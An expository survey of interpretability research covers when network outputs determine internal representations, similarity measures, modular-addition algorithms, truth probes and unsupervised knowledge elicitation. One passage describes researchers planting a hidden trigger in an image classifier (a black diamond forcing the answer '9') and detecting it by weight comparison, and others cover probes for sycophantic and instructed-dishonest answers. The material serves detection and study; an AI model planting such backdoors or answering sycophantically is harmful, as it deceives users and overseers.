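The first unit switches on at 0 in one network and at 1 in the other, but the outputs are the same because the second unit is off at both points and keeps the kink from reaching the output. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove a general version for networks with two hidden layers. Apart from special cases, the outputs fix the boundary where a first-layer unit switches if some second-layer unit is on somewhere along that boundary. The researchers also build networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable on its own but the whole network is not.

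All these theorems compare a network only with others of the same general type. Someone who doesn't know the architecture has more candidates to rule out. He and colleagues built a feed-forward twin for a recurrent parity network, and they prove that every recurrent network of the kind they study has such a twin for any chosen delay.

### The last layer, up to a linear map

Someone searching for a concept may care more about a network's activations than its weights. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove a theorem about activations that holds however the earlier layers work, provided the last step has the following form. The network represents an input x as a list of M numbers, f(x). Each possible output y also has a list of M numbers, g(y). The score of y is the dot product of the two lists, found by multiplying matching numbers and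 adding the results. The probability of y is proportional to e raised to that score. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the text so far and y is a candidate for the next token.

For any two outputs a and b, the form of the model gives

```
log p(a|x) − log p(b|x) = (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x)
```

If two models give the same probabilities, the left-hand side is the same for both, so each pair of outputs gives one linear equation relating f(x) to the other model's representation, f′(x). Solving M independent equations gives f′(x) = A f(x), where A is an invertible matrix that doesn't depend on x. The need for M independent equations is called the diversity condition, and meeting it takes at least M + 1 possible outputs. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and representations of 768 numbers, so it should meet the condition easily.

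A model with three outputs and two numbers in its representation makes this concrete:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the input | (u, v) | ((u + v)/2, (u − v)/2) |
| List for output a | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| List for output b | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| List for output c | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In both models the three scores are u, v and 0, so the probabilities are equal. The number u is the value of one unit in Model 1 and the sum of two units in Model 2, so a weighted sum of units recovers it from either model. The theorem guarantees that if two models agree exactly, any linear probe on the final representation of one has an equally good counterpart on the other.

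Here, behaviour alone reveals a substantial fact about the inside of a network. But the result requires the full probabilities, not just the top answer, and applies only to the last layer before the scores.

Roeder and colleagues checked the prediction on four sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. They compared representations by canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums in one model that correlate most strongly with weighted sums in the other. The average correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the two representations. The last layers of the four models correlated with one another much more strongly than three earlier layers did. In smaller experiments on images, the correlation rose with the amount of data and the size of the network. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the four GPT-2 models because they don't give identical probabilities, so the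 test is evidence only that it might hold approximately.

### Nearly equal outputs

An approximate version needs a measure of how close two models' outputs are. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one samples outputs from the first model and averages the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability for each output to the second's. It is zero when the models agree exactly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero while no linear map comes close to relating their representations.

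In their construction, the list for each output points in its own direction, and the representation of an input points closest to the list for the right output. A second model shuffles the directions among the outputs and moves the representations along with them. The lists are then made longer in both models, which pushes the probability of the right output towards 1. The representations don't change at all:

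| Length of the output lists | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The exact theorem does not carry over because its proof uses the ratios between all the probabilities, including tiny ones. Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, one model assigns "dog" a probability of one in a million and "spaceship" one in a billion, and another model does the reverse. This difference adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence. But the logarithm of the ratio of the "dog" probability to the "spaceship" probability is about 6.9 in the first model and −6.9 in the second, and the proof reconstructs the representation from these logarithms.

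Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This result is weaker than the theorem because the two networks' outputs were not nearly identical (the KL divergence between them was about 1.1). The researchers also limited each representation to two numbers, which leaves little room to arrange ten classes the same way twice.

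Nielsen and colleagues define a different distance between networks, based on how log-probabilities vary, and prove that a small distance guarantees similar representations. Their CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to be useful, but in simulations wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a related guarantee using differences between the scores themselves. It also applies the result to distillation, in which engineers train a student network to imitate a teacher's outputs. A student trained to a small KL divergence can match the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Students trained to match the scores kept more of these concepts.

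### Linear networks

The matrix A in the theorem of Roeder and colleagues has a simple counterpart in a network with no nonlinear units at all. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations, and multiplies those by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix A of the right size,

```
W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)
```

so one can replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, and the output stays the same for every input.

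A network that adds two numbers can have hidden units that hold x₁ and x₂ and an output unit that adds them. Applying the matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) to the hidden layer gives a second network, whose hidden units hold x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and whose output unit copies the first of them. The second network has the sum in its hidden layer, while the first forms it only at the output, but no test of their outputs can tell them apart. A linear probe can't either, because it finds the sum in both hidden layers, doing the addition itself for the first network.

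The choice of A also changes which inputs have similar hidden representations. If A multiplies the first hidden unit by 100, inputs that differ in x₁ move far apart and inputs that differ only in x₂ stay close together, although the output depends on x₁ and x₂ in the same way. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which a linear network places items in a hierarchy perfectly while its hidden representations of the items form the outline of an elephant.

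Neuroscientists and AI researchers often compare networks by making a table for each one of the similarities between its representations of every pair of inputs. If the columns of a matrix H are the hidden representations, the table is HᵀH. The change of weights replaces H with AH, so the table becomes HᵀAᵀAH, which in general equals the original only if A is a rotation or a reflection. Across the full set of perfect solutions, the table can therefore take almost any form.

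Braun and colleagues also identify two smaller sets of solutions in which the task and the data completely determine the table. One set minimises the sum of the squared weights, and the other minimises the size of the hidden activations and the output weights. Within each set, solutions differ only by rotations and reflections, and similar positions in the hierarchy have similar representations.

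Robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards these solutions, but robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't, because input noise passes through the product W₂W₁, which is the same whatever A is. In the network with the enlarged hidden unit, an error of 0.01 in this unit's outgoing weight changes the output by x₁, compared with 0.01x₁ in the original network. So similar representations in two networks may show that both are economical or robust, in addition to anything they show about the function the networks compute.

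ReLUs remove most of this freedom, because mixing two activations before applying r is not the same as mixing them afterwards. Only reordering activations and rescaling them by positive factors give the same result either way. But transformers also multiply some pairs of matrices with nothing nonlinear between them, as when an attention head copies information from one position to another, and there the choice of A is free again.

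### The effect of training history

The theorems describe which differences are possible. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, measured how much difference remains when two networks start with the same weights and finish with the same training. The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. In each of 20 pairs, one network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits for 10,000 updates, with the same examples in the same order.

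In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate, and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Mutlu compared the insides of these pairs using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks arrange the same inputs in the same pattern. CKA equals 1 if the patterns are identical apart from rotation and overall size. The "representation-history score" is 1 minus the average CKA at two layers. The score averaged 0.1387 and ranged from 0.103 to 0.212.

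The matched networks were right equally often, but they gave different answers on 3.06 per cent of the test images. They therefore did not have the same extension, and some of the internal difference may correspond to those different answers.

More training did not remove the difference. In five pairs trained to 50,000 updates, the score was 0.190 and the networks disagreed on 2.93 per cent of images. The score was 0.162 in a variant where both stages contained all ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other, so the effect does not need two separate sets of digits.

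Two networks can hold the same information and still score above zero, because CKA is also sensitive to the stretching that a matrix A can produce. Mutlu trained new linear probes on the 20 pairs, and the probes differed in accuracy on average by only 0.09 percentage points with 500 examples of each digit and by 0.58 points with 50. The information was present in both networks but somewhat easier to learn from one. The score is hard to judge without knowing how far apart two networks with the same history would end up if only the random order of their examples differed.

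Networks that look alike can also respond differently to further training. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, saved small transformers at various stages of training, tripled their penalty on large weights for 200 steps, and measured the effect on test loss at 500 steps. Repeated trials from the same saved stage gave similar results, so the response was a stable property of that stage. Fifteen internal measurements helped predict the response within a training run, but didn't reliably identify stages from different runs that would respond alike. They appeared to give a 16.1 per cent improvement, but 30 per cent of placebo trials did as well or better.

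### What similarity measures miss

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, show the opposite problem, in which networks with different internal organisation match closely on standard measures. They trained two groups of networks on MNIST, with 20 random starts for each group. One group was trained normally, while the other had an extra loss term that pushed hidden units to specialise in particular digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent in both groups.

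They compared both groups with ordinary networks, using three standard measures. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two networks' tables of distances between inputs. CKA is the measure Mutlu used. Procrustes analysis rotates one set of representations onto the other and measures how well they fit. The researchers' own measure, based on the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, compares relations between units rather than between inputs.

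| Similarity to ordinary networks | Ordinary group | Specialised group |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the small differences in the first three rows is statistically significant. A toy case shows why these measures do not detect the change. Suppose a network represents a 3 as (1, 0) and an 8 as (0, 1), so each unit responds to only one digit. Rotating both points by 45 degrees gives about (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7). Both units now respond to both digits, but the distance between the digits is the same. All three measures depend only on such relations between inputs.

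A rotation does not matter if a concept can be any weighted sum of activations, so the standard measures are right to ignore it in that case. But it would falsify the claim that a particular unit detects the digit 3. The two groups were equally accurate on clean images, but when the images were sufficiently blurred, the ordinary networks averaged 31.8 per cent accuracy and the specialised ones 28.2 per cent. A wider behavioural test would therefore have revealed at least part of the difference between them.

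### Clocks and pizzas

With modular addition, researchers can test a network on every input and still ask what procedure it uses. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, so 7 + 8 = 3 on a twelve-hour clock. Truong's networks used 97 numbers instead of twelve, which gives 9,409 pairs to add.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did this, and others later called its procedure the "clock". The network places each number on a circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240 degrees. Adding the angles gives 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, the position of 3. The network stores positions as coordinates, however, so to add the angles α and β it has to multiply coordinates:

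```
cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β
```

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that avoid this multiplication. They place the numbers on the same circle but take the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle. The midpoint between 7 and 8 is at 225 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 450 degrees, so the answer is again 3. Doubling the angle requires only absolute values, which two ReLUs can compute, since |z| = r(z) + r(−z).

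The "pizza" method fails for numbers that are opposite each other on the clock, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. Actual networks use several circles, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers, and add up the results. This helps because a pair of numbers that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another.

The weakness shows in the scores that the networks give to each possible answer c. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the formula for the pizza. On a circle where each step is an angle of k, the scores are

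```
clock:   cos(k(a + b − c))
pizza:   |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))
```

Both the clock and pizza procedures give the right answer the highest score, but the pizza's scores shrink as the inputs a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. The two procedures therefore have the same extension if the output is only the top answer, but not if it is the full list of scores. One of the measures that *The Clock and the Pizza* uses to tell them apart is how much the scores depend on the distance between a and b. Recording more of a network's behaviour can thus give evidence about which procedure it uses.

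The 2023 researchers also used a behavioural test on one part of the network. To confirm that one layer doubles the angle, they listed its outputs for every possible input. This establishes what the layer outputs for each input, but not how its units produce those outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* seeks to explain this by treating the layer as a numerical integration, in which each unit contributes one term to a sum that approximates an integral.

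McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that a number below 15 is determined by its remainders on division by 3 and by 5. To add 7 and 12 on a clock with 15 hours, one can add the remainders separately:

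```
remainders on division by 3:   1 + 0 = 1
remainders on division by 5:   2 + 2 = 4
```

The only number below 15 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5 is 4, which is the right answer. If the clock has a prime number of hours, such as 97, that number has no smaller factors except 1, so a network has to use approximate groups instead. It arranges the numbers around several circles. Each circle narrows the answer down to numbers that lie close together on it, and the circles together leave only one. McCracken and colleagues predict that the number of features a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours on the clock, and their experiments on transformers and simpler networks confirm this.

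This work doesn't refute the earlier distinction. As *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) sets out, the clock and the pizza start from the same circles and differ in how they combine the two positions. Someone who describes the procedure as "combine partial answers from several circles" will count them as the same, and someone who includes the step that combines two points on one circle will count them as different. A claim that two networks agree in procedure therefore has to state the level of detail at which it compares them. (Whether a single fixed network can fit several such descriptions is a separate problem.)

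### Comparing weights directly

Behavioural comparisons cover only the inputs tested, while a direct comparison of weights counts harmless reorderings and rescalings as differences. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) propose tensor similarity, a measure that avoids both problems for a special class of networks. These networks replace the ReLU with a bilinear unit, which computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. The whole network is then a polynomial, and two polynomials are equal for all real inputs exactly when their coefficients match.

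For example, one unit that multiplies x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂ does the same as two units that square x₁ and x₂, followed by a subtraction:

```
(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²
```

The two networks have quite different weights and even different numbers of units, but expanding the product shows that the coefficients agree. Tensor similarity makes this comparison for large networks layer by layer, since writing out the full polynomial would take far too much memory. The result is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. The version used in the experiments also equals the average agreement, suitably scaled, between the networks on random inputs from a normal distribution, and it can be computed without running any tests.

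In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden exception much like the combination lock. They trained a network on photographs of house numbers and taught it to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. Comparing outputs on clean images missed the change, but tensor similarity detected it and traced it to the output for 9. In another experiment, on modular addition, tensor similarity showed that a network's internal structure kept changing after its accuracy on new examples had jumped from chance to perfect.

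Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the two networks have the same extension, up to a constant factor, although they describe their method as verifying identical internal logic. The measure deliberately ignores how many units a calculation uses and which layers it happens in, so it would treat "add 2 3" and "5" as the same. The guarantee is still stronger than any finite set of tests can give. It also applies to parts of a network, for which "all inputs" includes activations that the earlier layers never produce.

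The measure doesn't apply to standard transformers. It requires networks with bilinear units and a form of attention that multiplies two patterns together and skips the usual step of turning scores into weights that sum to 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues report that such transformers perform about as well as standard ones on language, and their largest test used a language model with two layers of attention. They doubt that any measure for the networks in use today could be independent of the data, unaffected by symmetries and practical to compute.

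## Finding a feature by its labels or by its relations

Comparing whole networks doesn't show which part of a network, if any, represents a particular concept. To find it, researchers need a description of the concept that they can check against activations. Most use labelled examples, which are a sample of the concept's extension. Others specify how the concept's values must relate to one another, then search for a feature whose values satisfy those relations.

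### Training a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, looked for features that separate true statements from false ones. Many of their statements had the form "The city of Paris is in France". They ran a language model on each statement and recorded one layer's activations at the final full stop. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these are a list of 4,096 numbers. They subtracted the average list from each one and trained a linear probe:

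```
p = σ(w · h)      where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Here h is the list of activations for a statement, w is a list of 4,096 weights, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The result p is the probe's probability that the statement is true. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w to make p high for statements labelled true and low for those labelled false.

The usual score for a probe is its AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher p than a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards scores 0. A high score on new statements shows that some weighted sum of the activations separates the true statements from the false ones in that collection, but not that the sum represents truth or that the network uses it.

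### A correlated concept

The probes were almost perfect on plain statements about cities from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", they scored close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, which means they consistently ranked false statements above true ones.

A simple explanation is that these probes had found a different concept, "names a city with its own country". The plain statements in the training data are true exactly when they fit this description, and negated statements are true exactly when they don't. The measurements by Poulis and colleagues fit this explanation. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation, and a direction that works for both kinds of statement accounted for about 10 per cent. The balance shifted in the middle layers, where probes trained on plain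 statements also worked on negated ones.

Truth probes have long had this problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier probes failed on negations, and that Marks and Tegmark suspected these probes were detecting something merely correlated with truth. The 2026 study therefore prioritises how well its probes transfer to new kinds of data.

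Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that a set of instances underdetermines a concept's meaning. One of his examples is an image network that learned to recognise airfields and hangars, and seemed to acquire the concept "airplane" in the process. He writes that where people see a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. He compares this to Quine's argument that the same evidence can fit several accounts of what a word refers to. Synthetic images could help, since one can draw a plane without the bars, but each new image rules out only particular alternative interpretations.

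### A probe that learns the task itself

A probe is also a trained model, so it may itself have learned to do a task that people credit to the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. Grammatical information doesn't help with this second task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

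| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference "selectivity". The large probe's 97.3 per cent is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same probe learns an arbitrary tagging almost as well. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may be more accurate on the first layer because word identities are easier to read there.

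*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to how these control tasks work. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for the control task is therefore a pure memoriser, while tagging real sentences requires more than memorising. Low selectivity also shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task.

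Researchers still use the idea, with controls designed to rule out specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states from the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, with an average lead in AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they must use information other than position.

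### Information that the network does not use

Suppose a network that predicts house prices has a hidden unit that copies the year of construction from the input, but all the weights out of that unit are zero. A probe can recover the year perfectly from this unit, even though removing it would not change any prediction. Real cases are less clear-cut because a trained network seldom has weights of exactly zero.

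Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report a possible example in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They found a direction in a language model's activations that separated true from false across many kinds of statement, and other directions that worked for only one kind. They then added each direction to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as it answered 1,024 factual questions. On average, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one rose by 0.05 with the specialised directions and fell by 0.07 with the general one. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specialised ones, and that only the specialised ones affect the output.

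The effects are small. A change of 0.05 raises the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5 per cent. The questions also tested only factual knowledge, which favours directions found with factual statements. Adding the general direction was slightly harmful, but it would have had no effect if nothing in the network used that direction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model doesn't use this direction as a general signal of truth than that the model doesn't use it at all.

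### New domains and new combinations

In the same study, Ying and colleagues tested how well truth probes generalise across five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. They failed on two other sets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie. A probe for literal truth should have ranked the second set backwards and scored near 0, so the probes had not cleanly found literal truth either.

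A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. The failures therefore show only that labels from one domain didn't single out a shared feature, not that the model lacks one. Further training of the model also affects transfer. For a 70-billion-parameter model, transfer to the sycophantic answers scored 0.74 before the model was trained to be a chatbot and 0.62 afterwards.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing a concept in advance. This small network learns, without labels, to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People then name a direction by looking at the inputs on which it is most active, so the name again comes from a sample of an extension.

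In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on new combinations of known concepts. For example, the training data might pair concept A with B and B with C, while the test data pairs A with C. Sparse autoencoders fitted the training combinations but failed on the new ones. A slower method given the true dictionary recovered the concepts almost perfectly, so the information needed to recover them was present. The autoencoders failed mainly because the directions in their learned dictionaries were substantially wrong.

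A linear probe can also fail on new combinations because a network may store more concepts than a layer has activations, which makes the concepts overlap. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that if a layer stores a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover them from about 920 activations, but a linear one needs about 20,000. Many language models have about 4,000 per layer. A concept can therefore be recoverable from a layer even though no linear probe recovers it reliably.

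*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) adds that a sparse-autoencoder feature may detect an unfamiliar concept accurately but cover only part of it. On a set of photographs, a linear classifier scored 0.998 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The best feature combinations from two sparse autoencoders scored 0.897 and 0.752. The classifier had the advantage of labels, and all the scores are for images seen in training, so they show a difference in access to the information more than a failure to generalise.

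### Searching by relations

To train a probe on labelled examples, someone has to know the correct labels. If a model assigned values to outcomes, nobody could list those values to train the probe. Hänni, writing for a research team in 2023, proposed searching by relations instead. A researcher writes down the relations that a set of concepts satisfies, then looks for features in the network that satisfy the same relations.

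Hänni compares this to a way of defining scientific terms that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Take a toy theory: "Electrons have charge. Things with charge tickle you. Electrons cause lightning." To form its Ramsey sentence, one replaces the new terms with variables and says that something fits:

```
There are properties X and Y such that
everything with X has Y,
everything with Y tickles you, and
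everything with X causes lightning.
```

"Electron" and "charge" then stand for whatever properties make the sentence true. This defines both terms by their role, as Benacerraf defined 3 by its place among the numbers. But the definition picks out two particular properties only if no others make the sentence true, and here others do. X and Y could both be the property of tickling you and causing lightning. They could even be properties that nothing has, since a claim about everything with X is true if nothing has X.

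To apply the idea to a network, Hänni turns each relation into an equation between a feature's values on related inputs. Each equation becomes a loss, which is zero when the equation holds and grows as the two sides move apart. One then searches for the feature with the lowest total loss. Before trusting the result, one should ask whether anything else at least as natural would fit equally well, and if so, add a relation that the alternative does not satisfy.

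Each label is an equation for one input, such as "the value here is 1", so labelled examples are a special case of relations. Hänni therefore sees labels and relations as two ends of a scale. A concept must be natural for the model if a few general equations can locate it, but it may not be if locating it takes thousands of labels.

### Truth as a worked case

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already run a search of this kind for truth, called contrast-consistent search. They turned each yes/no question into a pair of texts. "Are cats mammals?" became one text that ended in "Yes" and another that ended in "No". Call the two answers Q and not Q. The most obvious difference between the texts is the last word, so the researchers subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did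 the same for "No". They then trained a linear probe, without any labels, to minimise the sum of two losses:

```
consistency:   (1 − p(Q) − p(not Q))²
confidence:    min(p(Q), p(not Q))²
```

The consistency loss requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The confidence loss requires one of them to be close to 0. Neither is enough alone, as the second and third rows show:

| p(Q) | p(not Q) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
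|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the unsupervised probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one reply, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the unsupervised probe's accuracy did not fall (82.1 per cent before, 83.8 after).

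The losses don't determine which end of the scale means "true". A probe that gives 1 to every false statement and 0 to every true one has zero loss, so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate. They note that conjunctions could resolve this in principle. Church's booleans illustrate why, since swapping true and false leaves the term for "not" unchanged but exchanges "and" with "or".

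### Any yes/no property fits

The reasoning behind the method was that few other features would satisfy the same relations as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the losses themselves favour truth over nothing. Let q be any yes/no property of questions, with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. Set p(Q) = q and p(not Q) = 1 − q. Then

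```
consistency:   (1 − q − (1 − q))² = 0
confidence:    min(q, 1 − q)² = 0      because q is 0 or 1
```

Let q be the property of starting with the letter D. The probe wrongly answers "yes" to "Do cows lay eggs?" and "no" to "Are cats mammals?", but its loss is still zero.

A second theorem covers probes that aren't certain. Any probe can be changed to give any desired pattern of answers by replacing both probabilities in a pair with 1 minus themselves wherever its answer differs from the desired one. For instance, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss stays at 0.01. The original confidence loss changes from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because it favours values near 0 and not values near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by taking the smallest of p(Q), p(not Q), 1 − p(Q) and 1 − p(not Q). With that correction, the reversal never changes the loss.

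These theorems show that the rival probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe on a particular network's activations can compute them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

### What the searches found

Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Unsupervised probes could distinguish positive reviews from negative ones without the extra word, but their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance when it was added. Many of the contrast-consistent probes instead perfectly separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", while others trained on the same data from different random starting weights did not.

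A feature that registered only "Banana" would fail the consistency test, because it would have the same value for both texts in a pair. The probe needs a feature that combines the extra word with the answer, such as "positive with Banana, or negative with Shed". Chinchilla's activations evidently contained one, although it has no obvious use.

In a test with a more realistic distraction, the prompt included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the feature the probes found might instead be only whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the answer. The effect was weaker in a model with extra training to follow instructions, but that model's probes also predicted Alice's view when the prompt repeated her opinion.

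In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and always giving the wrong answer when the topic is a company, without stating her view of the text in question. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave her wrong answer for companies, while performing well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

One of the simpler methods finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. It does not use consistency, yet its predictions matched those of contrast-consistent search more often than expected from the two methods' accuracies alone. This suggests that the logical relations contributed little to the results, and that both methods were finding whichever feature was most prominent.

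*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the same problem. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. The paper proposes grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately, which can remove a distraction such as "Banana".

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on more natural distractions. One dataset labelled each political claim for accuracy and, separately, for political leaning, which was unrelated to accuracy. Most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Combining several probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, sometimes helped, but not reliably.

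A newer method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows the method's limit with a deliberately odd concept of quality, under which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing. This was almost inevitable, because nothing in its instructions or relations referred to the sun.

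### Values, utilities and Newman's objection

Hänni had noticed similar gaps in the proposal's own examples. Consider a search for a game-playing network's estimate of a position's value, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position is worth v to one player, it is worth −v to the other. But any odd function t, meaning one for which t(−v) = −t(v), preserves this relation. If t(1) = 1, certain wins also keep their value. One such function is

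```
t(v) = sin(5πv/2)

t(1) = 1      t(0.6) = −1      t(−0.6) = 1
```

This feature satisfies the relations, yet it gives a promising position the value of a guaranteed loss. Hänni suggests checking calibration afterwards, by comparing a feature's values with how games turn out. That would rule out this feature, but like labelling, it relies on evidence from outside the relations.

A search for utility has the same problem. The utility of a lottery should be the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, but the expected value of any quantity follows this rule. If a lottery offers an even chance of a holiday with ten hours of flying or a book with none, the expected flying time is five hours. A search for a feature that follows the rule could therefore find expected flying time instead of utility.

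The mathematician Max Newman raised a general form of this difficulty in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that any collection with enough things in it has any structure you like. For example, someone might claim that some relation arranges four things in a line. Any four things make this true, because we can put them in any order and let the relation consist of the pairs of neighbours. The claim therefore amounts only to the claim that there are at least four things. Philosophers later raised the same objection to Ramsey sentences. The words left unreplaced in a Ramsey sentence, such as "lightning", impose some conditions, but beyond those the sentence again amounts to little more than a claim about how many things there are.

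The objection applies to truth because many assignments of true and false satisfy the same relations. With 20 questions and a pair of answers to each, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways to mark one answer in each pair true and the other false, and all of them satisfy the relations perfectly. Labelling the answers to another question halves the number of assignments that remain.

More logic removes some of them, but not enough. Hänni considers requiring coherence under every rule of inference. For example, P and "if P then R" should not both be true when R is false:

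```
min(p(P), p(if P then R), 1 − p(R)) = 0
```

This excludes self-contradictory assignments. But all of Carnap's state-descriptions pass, including those in which Paris is in Australia, because logic doesn't distinguish actual circumstances from merely possible ones.

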